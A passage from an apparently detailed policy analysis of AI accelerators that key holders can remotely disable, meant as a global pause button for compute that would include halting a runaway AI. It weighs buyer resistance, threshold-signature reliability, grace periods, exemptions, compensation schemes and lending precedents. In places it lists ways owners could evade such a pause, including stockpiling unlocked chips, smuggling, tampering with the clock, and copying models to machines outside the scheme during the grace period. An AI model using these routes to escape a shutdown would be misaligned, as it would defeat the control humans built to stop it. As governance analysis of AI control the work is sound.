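It is unclear how much of that fall the rules caused. In a 2007 Commerce Department survey for the US Air Force, space companies blamed export controls for more than $2 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, but companies that want looser rules have a reason to give high estimates. A collapse in the telecommunications industry also cut satellite orders soon after the rules took effect, and European manufacturers had already been catching up with help from their governments. Comparing market shares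 before and after 1999 can't separate the effect of the rules from these other causes.

The label was also wrong. American suppliers had sold Thales Alenia Space controlled parts as if they were unrestricted, and the company ended the product line in 2013 after this came to light. A buyer looking for AI chips free of outside control would have the same difficulty checking every component. By 2013 Congress had allowed the president to relax the rules, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial communications satellites back to milder controls.

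The satellite precedent supports the industry's claim that customers will pay to avoid needing another country's permission. The effect may be stronger for chips that can be stopped remotely, because ITAR could block an export or a launch but gave nobody a way to switch off a satellite in orbit. But European companies could already build complete, competitive satellites in 1999, and the world ordered only a few dozen large ones a year. Rival chip makers would have to produce millions of accelerators in factories they don't yet have.

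### Chips that the largest buyers design themselves

Nvidia may lose more business to its own customers than to Huawei. Google already trains its leading models on its TPUs, and Amazon designs an accelerator called Trainium. Both companies have good engineers, mature software and access to TSMC. If a rule covered Nvidia's chips but not theirs, a hyperscaler with an L of 5.5% would prefer its own design even if it cost 5.8% more per unit of work. For some tasks, its own design may already cost less.

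A badly worded rule could easily miss the accelerators that hyperscalers design. Hyperscalers mostly keep these chips, so a rule about chips "sold" to customers might not apply. A rule limited to exports, like the Chip Security Act, would leave out every accelerator that stayed in the United States, whoever designed it. A company in Frankfurt could then avoid the lock by renting chips in Texas, although it would have to trust an American cloud operator and the US government instead.

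Smaller developers could follow the hyperscalers by renting TPUs or Trainium chips. The work would then move from one American supplier to another, and the scheme would cover less of the world's computing power each year even if no customer bought Chinese chips.

Nvidia could respond by cutting its prices. Nvidia (2026) reports that it keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs. If chips make up 60% of a data centre's cost, offsetting an L of 10% would require a price cut of about 17%, which would reduce Nvidia's gross profit on each chip by 22%. Offsetting an L of 40% would require a cut of two-thirds, which would reduce that profit by almost 90%. Nvidia could therefore afford to keep customers who worried mainly about a rare global pause, but not those who expected somebody to cut them off.

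### Older chips

Millions of accelerators already run without the mechanism, and a rule that applied only to new chips would make the existing ones more valuable. If a new disableable chip costs $40,000, and an older one does half as much work each year with the same remaining life and running cost per unit of work, the older chip would normally be worth about $20,000. If buyers expected an L of 10%, they would pay up to $22,200 for the older chip, and at 40%, up to $33,300. In practice, older chips use more electricity for the same work and wear out sooner, which would lower all three prices.

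Buyers who saw the rule coming would stock up on ordinary chips. Nvidia made four to five million AI chips in 2025, according to its chief executive at the time, and McGuire assumes it would make 50% more in 2026. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong show that a large stock of ordinary chips can sit in one place until there is a buyer or a permit.

This stock would matter less as newer chips outnumbered and outperformed it. Suppose the world's total computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the lock, and nobody retires an old one. Chips without the lock would make up half of the total after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. A pause could cut computing power by 90%, the bottom of Buterin's range, about three years and four months after the rule began. A 99% cut would not be possible for more than six and a half years. Retirements would shorten both periods, but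 higher resale prices would give owners a reason to keep old machines running.

Smugglers would also profit from the premium. CSIS cites an estimate that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips reached China through unofficial channels, and Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China this way in three months. The same traders could move second-hand accelerators to the buyers who most wanted to avoid the lock.

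Petrie's firmware update could reduce the premium by adding the lock to chips already in use. Chips kept offline and never updated would then be worth the most. Without such an update, a company with a large fleet of ordinary accelerators would gain from the rule, because its old chips would hold their value while newer competitors had to buy chips with the lock.

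## Which changes to the design would make buyers more willing?

A better design can reduce a buyer's risk rather than compensate for it with a lower price. But most changes that make the chips safer to own also make a pause slower, smaller or easier to evade.

Much of the relevant engineering comes from research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. This is the general name for Aarne and Petrie's sealed case, which holds a second processor, the "guarantee processor", beside the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that erases its secret keys if somebody breaks into the case, and that can permanently disable the accelerator. Requiring regular approval is only one of the rules it could enforce.

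### Key holders that fail

Suppose each of three key holders misses one week in 1,000, and their failures are independent. A chip that needs all three signatures gets them in 99.7% of weeks (0.999³), so its approval lapses about once every 6.4 years.

If any two signatures are enough, a lapse happens only when at least two holders fail in the same week:

chance of a lapse = 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

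That is one week in about 334,000, or once every 6,400 years. But a pause then needs two refusals.

The figure of 6,400 years is unreliable because real failures are often connected. Three holders might rent servers from the same cloud operator, run the same signing software or install the same faulty update. A hacker who gets into one can try the same method on the others. If a tenth of each holder's missed weeks have a cause that stops every holder at once, a shared failure happens one week in 10,000 and accounts for nearly all the lapses under the looser rules.

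| Signatures needed | Time between lapses, all failures independent | Time between lapses, a tenth shared | Refusals needed for a pause | Keys a thief needs to fake approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 6.4 years | 6.8 years | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 6,400 years | 187 years | 2 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 1,900 years | 177 years | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.9 million years | 192 years | 3 | 3 |

When some failures affect several holders at once, the three looser rules are about equally reliable, so designers can choose between them on other grounds. A four-of-five rule is harder to defeat with stolen keys than a two-of-three rule, and any two holders can still start a pause. The holders could make shared failures rarer by using different software and suppliers and installing updates on different days, which costs money but doesn't weaken the pause.

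A looser rule also protects buyers from one holder that refuses for a bad reason. If each of three holders independently has a 2% yearly chance of refusing, requiring two approvals instead of all three cuts the yearly risk of a stop from 5.9% to 0.12%. Some connection between the holders is useful here, because strong evidence of danger would probably persuade several of them, whereas a bribe or a political quarrel might affect only one. The pause could still start late, because a second holder has to be convinced during an emergency. Aarne and Petrie point out that two of the three holders could also refuse together to extract concessions from the third.

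Losing a key is worse than missing a weekly approval. Petrie warns that the chips would never run again if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys. Under Buterin's rule, destroying just one body's key would stop them permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another target for thieves.

### More time before the chips stop

How often key holders issue approvals and how long each approval lasts are separate choices. If holders issue an approval every week but each one is valid for four weeks, the chips keep running through three missed approvals in a row. The holders then have three weeks after the first missed date to repair the fault before any chip stops.

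A deliberate pause would take longer to begin, because the chips would run for another three to four weeks after the key holders stopped signing, compared with a week at most under Buterin's terms. An owner could use that time to save its work and warn customers. It could also finish the training run that had alarmed the key holders, or copy its models to machines outside the scheme.

Slowing the chips during the grace period would limit how much work they could do without approval. If a chip ran for one week at full speed and then three weeks at quarter speed, those three weeks would add only three-quarters of a week's normal work. A live service could stay up for its most important customers while the key holders fixed their systems.

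The length of each approval could also vary. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each update to the chip's rules has its own lifetime, perhaps a month at first and longer once the software is stable. Key holders could likewise issue four-week approvals in calm periods and one-week approvals when warning signs appeared. They would have to switch early, because an owner could keep using its last four-week approval until it expired. Everyone would also learn from the switch that a pause might be coming.

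Dalrymple (2025), who first proposed flexHEGs, suggests much faster control in *flexHEG*. Chips should be able to receive new rules about every 10 minutes, so that authorities can respond to an AI catastrophe. Few buyers would accept a chip that stopped after missing one update. Buyers might accept frequent updates if the chip could run for weeks without them, but then an owner could ignore an unwelcome update for just as long.

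The chip also needs a trustworthy clock. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if a chip counts cycles instead of days, its owner can leave it idle and save the allowance for later. A company that expected a pause could stockpile permitted computation this way, and could stockpile more if each approval lasted longer.

### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

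Some buyers object less to losing most of their computing power than to losing all of it. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimum level of performance that nobody can take away. A minimum that is too low is nearly worthless to the owner, but if it is too high, pausing the chips achieves little.

Buterin's target of a 90–99% cut in the world's computing power leaves little room for covered chips to keep running. Suppose 5% of computing power is outside the scheme and covered chips slow to 10% of their normal speed. The world then keeps 5% + 0.95 × 10% = 14.5% of its computing power, a cut of only 85.5%. If covered chips slow to 5% instead, the cut is just over 90%, and if they slow to 1%, it is about 94%.

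Even 10% wouldn't let an indebted owner cover its loan payments at normal prices. The megawatt with a $40 million loan would earn about $1.3 million a year, while the loan payments would be $10.6 million. Rents would have to rise eightfold to cover the loan alone. Scarcity might well push rents that high, but a lender couldn't count on it.

Slowing every chip equally also favours the largest owners. A company with a million chips running at 5% speed still has the computing power of 50,000, possibly enough to train a powerful model, while a hospital with four chips is left with a fifth of one chip. The guaranteed minimum that Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights is better targeted, because it protects small clusters. The guarantee processors would check that each cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger cluster. The hospital could then keep using all four chips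 without anyone having to put it on a list.

The same minimum would cover finished models that authorities had approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues point out that most chips serving customers might then never need regular approval, and owners would apply only for chips they wanted to use for development. This would be worth far more to a cloud operator than a slow chip, because much of its income could continue.

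However, this would limit what a pause could do. If half of the covered computing power were running approved models when the holders stopped signing, the pause could cut the total by at most half. That might be acceptable if the only aim were to stop the training of new models, but Buterin also wants the cut to help people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway AI, which could be a model that was already running. The guarantee is also hard to correct. Authorities might discover that a model was dangerous only after approving it irrevocably, and they couldn't force owners to install a repair if somebody found a flaw in the fallback rules.

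### Why exemptions spread

If a government preferred to exempt hospitals, power grids and emergency services, the scheme would need a register of exempt chips and a separate way to approve them, because a chip can't detect who benefits from its work. Many hospitals rent their computing, so the register would have to include machines inside large commercial data centres.

Once key holders can approve a hospital's chips separately, they can do the same for a bank, an army or a favoured company. Buyers then lose the main protection of the common signature. Each exemption also leads to requests for more, because a company that has to stop will point to a competitor that doesn't. And if rents rise tenfold during a pause, the owner of an exempt chip has a strong incentive to rent it out for uses the exemption wasn't meant to cover.

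Exemptions also give the officials who hold the keys less reason to hesitate before starting a pause. They have to be very sure before starting one that would close hospitals, but they might be less careful if it would hurt only a few unpopular AI companies. Those companies would then have more reason to refuse the chips.

A hospital could instead keep a few small machines outside the scheme, since Buterin would exempt everything below industrial scale. Such machines would count towards the 1–10% of computing power that a pause leaves running, but they would be scattered in small numbers across many places, which would make them hard to combine for a large training run.

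### Protection against spying and abuse

Buterin's common signature only has to travel inwards, so a site could receive it through a data diode, a device that physically lets data move in only one direction. Dalrymple requires this for flexHEGs. He also wants the owner to be able to trust that no future update will turn the chip into a secret surveillance tool, and that no authority has a hidden way to shut it down.

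Petrie's main off-switch requires the chip to send out random numbers, so it can't work through a diode that only lets data in. He sketches a variant in which each security block combines a fixed identity number with a count of the approvals it has used. A key holder could probably predict that combination and sign it in advance, so nothing would need to leave the site. The key holder would still know which chip it was approving, whereas Buterin's signatures reveal nothing about the customer.

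That privacy makes enforcement harder. If every chip accepts the same public signature, stolen and smuggled chips accept it too, and key holders can't cut off an owner who breaks the rules. Key holders also don't learn where chips are or how many are running, so inspectors would have to find out in other ways.

Publishing approvals helps to prevent secret favours. Under a two-of-three rule, two holders could announce a pause and then quietly sign approvals for a friendly government. Buterin's optional blockchain proof would make those approvals public, so everyone else could use them too. Without such proof, misconduct is hard to disprove. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a holder did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that contains its key.

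Buyers also need to know that the lock does only what its makers claim. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. A device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow any two that agree. One faulty processor then couldn't stop the chip, whereas it could in the design with one processor from each of two rival blocs. Publishing the enclosure's design is riskier because it would help attackers as well as auditors. Makers of tamper-resistant hardware usually keep their methods secret, since physical defences are easier to defeat than good cryptography.

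A chip's design can't determine which reasons for refusing approval are legitimate, but a law or treaty could list the permitted grounds, require the key holders to publish their evidence and make them renew a refusal every month. This would protect owners from having their chips stopped over an unrelated trade dispute. But the list might omit an unforeseen danger, and a court challenge could delay a pause. The chips would also stop without signatures even if the refusal was illegal, so owners would be protected only if a court could quickly order the key holders to sign.

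Dalrymple proposes building some limits into the chip itself, using updates that permanently rule out certain future restrictions. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, doubt that early versions could do this. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to check, and put the definitions in a layer of software that nobody could ever correct. The people who control the rules might also decline to limit their own power.

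An expiry date is simpler. Suppose the lock opened permanently after five years, and the world's computing power doubled every year. Chips more than five years old would then make up at most about 3% of the total, so it would still be possible to cut computing power by 90%, but not by 99%. Owners would get a better resale price and assurance that the scheme couldn't control their chips forever. The clock would have to resist tampering, since an owner who could move it forward could open the lock early.

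### What engineers have built so far

No complete flexHEG seems to exist. Petrie and Aarne mentioned one prototype in April 2025, which takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. Those measurements could help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but the prototype is far from a sealed device that enforces rules. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the individual parts between 2 and 6 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness and aimed for at least 7.

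Funding for research on these hardware controls has been small by chip-industry standards. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $1–4 million for flexHEG research. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million for a wider range of hardware controls. Petrie and Aarne describe a development programme that would cost $10–100 million.

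Some of the parts are already in commercial use. Google and Microsoft engineers told a US government workshop in January 2026 that cloud providers deploy secure hardware at scale (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, 2026). IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest US rating for resisting tampering, but an AI chip is harder to seal because it gives off much more heat. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a prototype, led by Northrop Grumman, in which a security component checks that its surroundings are safe before letting an Nvidia GPU process sensitive data. So at least one military buyer wants a lock on its GPUs, though to protect its own secrets.

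Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1–4 years to build the new parts into all leading accelerators, and that the new chips would need another 2.7–3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Parts added to existing machines could be ready in 2–4 years if the work went smoothly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra cost of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary use, and 5% if regulations required it.

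FlexHEGs could also let owners limit themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner accepts a rule for a fixed period, cannot cancel it and can prove to rivals that it is in force. A developer could promise not to train models above a certain size for six months if its competitors did the same. Buyers would find this much easier to accept than an outside veto, but it could not stop a company that had made no promise.

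### Objections, changes and costs

| Buyer's objection | Change | Gain to the buyer | Cost to the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders are unreliable | Two signatures of three are enough | A lapse about every 187 years instead of every 7, if a tenth of failures are shared | Two holders must refuse |
| Faults need time to repair | Weekly approvals last four weeks | Three weeks for repairs after the first missed signature | It starts three to four weeks after the last signature |
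| All service stops | Chips slow to 5% speed | Essential work can continue | The cut barely reaches 90% if 5% of computing power is outside the scheme |
| Small users and live services suffer | Small clusters and approved models keep running | Hospitals and many cloud services carry on | It mainly stops large-scale development, and mistaken approvals are permanent |
| Critical services stop | Key holders exempt named users | Those users keep full service | Others demand the same, and owners can misuse exempt chips |
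| Key holders may play favourites | Everyone uses the same published signature | Nobody can secretly favour or single out one owner | Stolen chips keep running too |
| The chip may leak secrets | Messages only go in | Nothing leaves the site | Key holders learn nothing about the chips' location or use |
| The lock may hide a flaw | Open design and independent inspection | Outsiders can check the lock | Attackers can study it too |
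| Refusals may be arbitrary | The law fixes the permitted grounds | An owner can challenge a refusal | Court cases cause delay, and new dangers may not qualify |
| The scheme may never end | The lock opens after five years | Better resale value | A 99% cut becomes impossible |

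## Could money or better access to chips win buyers over?

A better design lowers the risk of owning a chip that others can disable remotely, but doesn't remove it. Governments or sellers could compensate buyers for the remaining risk with money or with access to chips they couldn't otherwise get.

### A fair price for the risk

At Nscale's average price, if the yearly chance of an 18-month pause were 1%, the owner of a megawatt of chips would have an expected loss of $0.8 million over five years. At a 5% yearly chance, the expected loss would be $3.7 million. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts a gigawatt at roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 500 chips a megawatt. Each chip would then bring in about $134,500 over five years, and compensation of about $1,600 per chip would offset the expected loss at a 1% yearly chance, or about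 $7,400 at 5%.

| Yearly chance of a pause | Fair payment per chip | Per million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,600 | $1.6 billion |
| 5% | $7,300 | $7.3 billion |
| 10% | $13,300 | $13.3 billion |

The payments would be 28% lower at the price in IREN's contract with Microsoft. They would be higher for machines that use more power per chip. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, plans to install around 27,000 Nvidia GPUs using up to 84 megawatts. That is about 320 chips a megawatt, which would raise each payment by more than half. Older chips would need smaller payments. Burga's figures in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* imply a price of $25,000 for an H100. If that chip earned twice its price over its life, the payment needed to cover a yearly risk of 1–5% would be only about $600–2,750.

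Based on the table, compensating the owners of six million chips a year, roughly Nvidia's likely output in 2026, would cost $10 billion at a 1% risk and $44 billion at 5%. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that five big technology companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. The larger sum is about 6% of that. Governments have spent far less on access to computing. Congress approved $30 million to continue, through fiscal year 2026, a programme that gives American researchers computing power. The same amount would compensate the owners of about 4,000 chips at $7,300 each.

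Buyers also disagree about how large the risk is. If the scheme needed to win over buyers who put the yearly risk at 10%, and the government had to offer everyone the same amount per chip, the government would pay $13,300 for every chip, or $80 billion a year. Most of that money would go to buyers who would have accepted less.

### Paying at purchase or after a pause

These prices cover only the average loss, and an owner with large debts would ask for more. Suppose any pause would bankrupt the owner of one megawatt and cost it another $10 million in legal fees, forced sales and lost customers. At a 5% yearly risk, a pause has a 22% chance of starting within five years, so bankruptcy adds $2.2 million to the expected loss and raises the payment the owner would want from $3.7 million to about $5.9 million.

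Even a fair payment at purchase wouldn't keep such an owner in business. An owner that had borrowed $40 million would fall $14.8 million short during an 18-month pause. The $3.7 million payment would cover a quarter of that if the owner had saved all of it, but the owner would probably have spent it on more chips.

A promise to compensate owners after a pause would deal with this problem, because the money would arrive when they needed it. The government would pay nothing if no pause happened, but if one came when the chips had at least 18 months of life left, it would owe about $38,000 a chip, or $38 billion for every million chips. Buyers would have to trust a future government to pay this during an emergency. A buyer who thought there was a 50% chance of payment would value the promise at half its face value and want the other half in advance. The government would also have to pay quickly,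 since an indebted owner could go bankrupt while officials checked its claim.

For people who want a pause button, one advantage of paying buyers at purchase is that the money is already spent when officials decide whether to start a pause. A promise of compensation, like a state insurance backstop, gives officials a financial reason not to start one.

A government could pay buyers a modest sum at purchase and also put bonds in a trust that pays owners monthly whenever valid signatures stop. Lenders could count the trust as security for their loans. Funding the trust would be expensive, however, and if the government planned to issue the bonds only when a pause began, buyers would again have to rely on its word.

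### Export access as a reward

Most published proposals reward chip makers instead of paying buyers. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends "advance export market commitments". The name comes from advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product that meets a specification once it exists. Governments have used them to encourage companies to develop vaccines.

Under the CNAS version, the US Commerce Department would promise chip designers better access to foreign markets, rather than government purchases, if they built specified security features into their products. For example, it could promise to treat applications from lower-risk customers in China more leniently, or not to extend export controls to more countries. Export controls cost chip companies a great deal of revenue, so the promise could be valuable to them without costing taxpayers anything.

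An ordinary promise to buy would probably have less effect on AI chips than on vaccines, because a vaccine developer may fear that nobody will pay for its product, while Nvidia could sell nearly everything it made in early 2026. A government would have to pay extra for the lock or guarantee a very large order.

The example design in the CNAS proposal includes a security module that can disable a chip that lacks a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The module is meant for use against owners who obtained chips illegally or refused a check that the law required, not for stopping everyone's chips at once.

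A second CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), is more cautious. It suggests that the Commerce Department list security features that would exempt a chip from new export restrictions. For example, officials would normally approve sales to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam of chips that can verify their location, and refuse sales of chips that can't. The paper treats offline licensing as a possible later addition, and several governments and companies might have to agree before anyone could issue a licence. It explicitly does not advocate a remote shutdown that somebody could use at will.

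Burga worked out a specific version for the rules that the US government issued in January 2025. In many countries, those rules let a company import up to 1,700 H100s a year, or the equivalent, without an export licence. Burga would have cut the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate. In those countries, the certificate would have let a company import 1,500 more chips a year, which cost about $37.5 million. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the January rules, but a government could attach the same reward to other limits.

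To qualify, a chip would need tamper protection and at least one of two other features. It could let officials check its location, or it could slow down sharply if somebody moved or misused it, for instance by having its operating licence revoked. Most chip makers would presumably choose the location check, which is cheaper, nearly ready and less alarming to customers. A government that wanted the slowdown feature would have to offer a larger reward for it.

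Burga's precedent has a similar weakness. In 2016, the Commerce Department exempted sensitive data from some export rules if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major US cloud providers now offer and advertise services that meet the standard. But encryption also protects the customer's secrets, so customers had a reason to want it even without the exemption. An outside party's power to stop a chip gives its owner no comparable benefit.

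Export rewards would also miss chips that stay in the United States, as any rule limited to exports would.

### Research money, purchasing rules and tax credits

Both of CNAS's 2024 papers also call for public funding for research on tamper-proof enclosures and secure chips, and for tests in which experts try to break the protections. This would make a lock cheaper and more reliable, and might reduce accidental stops, but it wouldn't compensate anyone for a pause.

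Governments could also encourage adoption through their own purchases. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding tamper protection and attestation of a chip's software to security standards such as FedRAMP, which applies to cloud services used by US federal agencies. Governments could require the same features in chips for their most sensitive work. A supplier might then build one design for all its customers to avoid the cost of making two. The main obstacle is that no suitable standard exists for protecting AI chips from tampering.

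The purchasing proposal concerns chip security in general, so a chip could meet it without an off-switch. Extending it to chips that can be disabled remotely would be awkward for governments, because the agencies that handle the most sensitive work have the strongest reasons to reject chips that an outside party could stop.

A tax credit would pay the buyer directly, though CNAS, Burga, and Petrie and colleagues don't propose one. At Nscale's price, a credit of about 7% of the cost of building a data centre would cover a 5% yearly risk of a pause. The law could make owners repay it if they removed or bypassed the lock. But a loss-making company owes little tax, so an ordinary credit would help Microsoft more than a specialist cloud with heavy debts, which needs the money more. The government could avoid this by paying the credit in cash or letting companies sell it to each other.

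### When chips are scarce

In early 2026, many buyers would have valued faster delivery more than a discount. CNAS reported in May that chip manufacturing had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on AI companies' growth. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive estimated that demand for its most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. High-bandwidth memory was scarce too, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the shortage could last until 2030.

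Manufacturers couldn't increase supply quickly, because a new factory takes two to four years or longer to build. TSMC and the main memory makers had also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because earlier booms had ended with unsold chips. In the meantime, AI companies had to ration their services. Anthropic, for example, tightened usage limits at busy times. Elon Musk said his company xAI would take as many chips as suppliers would give it.

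A seller could therefore offer chips that can be disabled remotely to buyers who don't want to wait for ordinary ones. At Nscale's price, a chip earns about $2,240 a month. Suppose newer chips will make it worthless on a fixed date, so each month of delay loses a month of revenue. A buyer who put the yearly risk of a pause at 1% would accept the lock if the chip arrived three weeks sooner. At 5%, the chip would have to arrive just over three months sooner, and at 10%, about six months.

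The offer is even stronger if the buyer can't get ordinary chips at all. At Nscale's price, such a buyer could expect to lose up to 26% of the chips' revenue over five years and still cover the cost of building, before electricity and staff costs. That is more than twice the expected loss at a 10% yearly risk of a pause. A shortage of ordinary chips could therefore persuade buyers even when an affordable subsidy wouldn't.

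But somebody would have to control who gets chips first. Nvidia opposes kill switches, so it has no obvious reason to give priority to customers who accept them. A government could order it to, or use export licences to give those customers priority abroad. Other customers would then wait longer, because moving one buyer up the queue doesn't produce more chips.

The shortage might also end before the controls are ready. CNAS estimated that developing secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years, so work begun in December 2026 would finish between mid-2028 and late 2030. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, and rents were already falling by late November 2026. Buyers won't accept a lock in exchange for faster access once they no longer have to wait. Petrie's firmware version might be ready earlier, but it would be easier to defeat.

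### What Gulf buyers accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia show what buyers will accept for access to American chips. On 19 November 2025, the US government authorised G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring, but gave no details. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute was still urging the department to publish the requirements.

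G42 had used security as a selling point. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the company designed its controls to exceed the licence conditions and to prove that no chips were going to China. American companies in the UAE, which received approval first, also faced demands. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

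In February 2026, G42 announced a system that would build monitoring, location verification and cryptographic tracking into its data centres to show continuously how the chips were being used, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). Jacob Helberg of the US State Department said the approach could be "unprecedented".

These are significant concessions from a company backed by a foreign government. They go further than the location checks that American trade groups have opposed, because they also cover how the chips are used. But none of the published conditions lets anyone stop a chip that is already running. An unpublished condition might, but G42 was campaigning to reassure Washington and would probably have publicized its most striking concession.

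The United States relied on its control of future supply instead. G42 was building a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. A gigawatt needs 500,000 chips, and G42's 35,000 were 7% of that. If G42 broke the rules, the United States could withhold the rest. This would slow G42's growth but leave its existing chips working, so the threat is much easier to accept than a lock. The threat weakens as the buyer completes its data centres.

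The United States gave up much of this control in July 2026, when it stopped requiring licences for the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, to import AI chips, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* attributes the change to the UAE's military help. The UAE had also promised investments in the United States before the first approvals. Because of these other factors, nobody can tell how much of the UAE's access resulted from security measures such as G42's monitoring.

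The Gulf purchases are good evidence that a sovereign buyer will accept close monitoring when it badly wants chips and can't get equally good ones elsewhere. But the US doesn't seem to have asked for an off-switch, so the purchases are weak evidence that a buyer would accept one.

### A lock that makes lending possible

Some borrowers accept a remote lock because nobody would lend to them without it. The economists Gertler, Green and Wolfram tested this in *Digital Collateral* (2024) with Fenix International, then the largest seller of home solar systems in Uganda. Fenix sold panels and batteries on credit. If a customer missed a payment, Fenix could remotely stop the battery from supplying electricity until the customer paid again.

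Gertler and colleagues' working paper (2021), revised in 2023, describes the experiment. The researchers recruited about 3,300 customers who had already paid for their solar systems and wanted a loan for school fees. Each loan was worth about $81, required a $13 deposit and was due in 100 daily payments. The researchers randomly assigned customers to four groups:

1. The first group could borrow only if Fenix was allowed to lock the solar system after a missed payment.
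2. The second group could borrow on the same terms without the lock.
3. The third group received the same offer as the first, but those who accepted then learned that there would be no lock.
4. The fourth group received no offer.

The lock put some people off. Of the customers whom the call centre reached, 44% took the loan when it came with a lock and 51% when it didn't. But 66% of borrowers with a lock had repaid in full after 200 days, compared with 47% of those without one. The surprise in the third group let the researchers separate two causes of this improvement. About two-thirds of it came from the threat of losing electricity, and about a third from riskier borrowers turning the loan down. The published paper reports that the lock raised the lender's yearly rate of return by 49 percentage points.

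Borrowers also gained. In a typical household with three school-age children, the offer of a loan raised school enrollment from 88% to 91% and spending on schooling by about a quarter, and the researchers found no harm to household finances. However, the median household with a lock went without its solar power for 50 of the first 200 days. The researchers' model suggests that a moderate lock can be better than a severe one, because each locked day deprives the borrower of something valuable without giving the lender anything it can sell.

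The experiment shows that people will accept a lock in return for something they want, even when they expect to be locked out some of the time. The same idea has spread to richer countries. US lenders have fitted more than two million vehicles with devices that can stop them from starting, mostly for borrowers with poor credit.

### Could GPU lenders do the same?

Cheaper credit might make buyers more willing to accept accelerators that the lender can lock. For the megawatt with a $40 million loan, cutting the interest rate from 10% to 9% would save the owner about $270,000 a year, or $1.3 million over five years. That is more than the expected loss at a 1% yearly risk of a pause, but only about a third of the expected loss at 5%. To offset the expected loss at 5%, the lender would have to cut its rate by about 2.75 percentage points.

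A lock would probably help GPU lenders less than it helped Fenix. Fenix physically repossessed solar systems after fewer than 5% of defaults, because most customers lived in hard-to-reach places. A GPU lender knows where the data centre is and can go to court. Existing GPU-backed loans also rely on customer contracts, cash reserves and sometimes a parent company's guarantee. The threat of a lock works on borrowers who could pay but would rather not, but a cloud operator is more likely to default because it has run out of money, and locking its chips would cut off the income it needs to repay.

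Lenders can also use deposits to find reliable borrowers. *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, by Gertler, Green and Wolfram, reports a later trial in which a refundable deposit also improved repayment, because riskier applicants were less willing to pay it. A GPU lender that asked for a larger deposit might get some of the benefit of a lock without alarming its customers.

A lender's lock also differs from Buterin's in ways that matter to both sides of the loan.

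| | Lender's lock | Global pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the chips? | The borrower misses a payment | A key holder withholds its signature |
| Can the owner prevent it? | Usually, by paying | No |
| Whose chips stop? | One borrower's | Everyone's |
| What happens to the loan? | The threat encourages repayment | The borrower loses the income it needs to repay |
| Who wants the chips to restart? | The lender, which needs them to earn money | The key holder may not |

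A lender would therefore charge less interest on a loan for chips with a lock that it controlled, and more if outsiders controlled the lock. Manufacturers could build both locks into the same chip, with one key for the lender and others for the outsiders, but the lender's discount for its own lock might then be smaller than the extra interest it charged for the risk that the outsiders' lock would pause the chip.

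The Ugandan results also suggest a problem for any voluntary scheme. The lock deterred the households that valued their electricity most, as well as some that expected trouble repaying. Fenix could do without the second group. But a pause button has to cover both the developers who most want to keep computing and those who most expect to be stopped, and they would be the most likely to turn down a subsidy or an earlier delivery date. If the owners of more than a tenth of the world's computing power refused every offer, a pause couldn't cut computing power by even 90%, Buterin's minimum.

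## Would a legal mandate overcome resistance?

Supporters of the lock would need a law to cover chip owners that refused every offer. No covered company could then gain an advantage by refusing the lock while its rivals accepted it, but each would still lose as much from a shutdown as it would without the law.

### What compulsion changes

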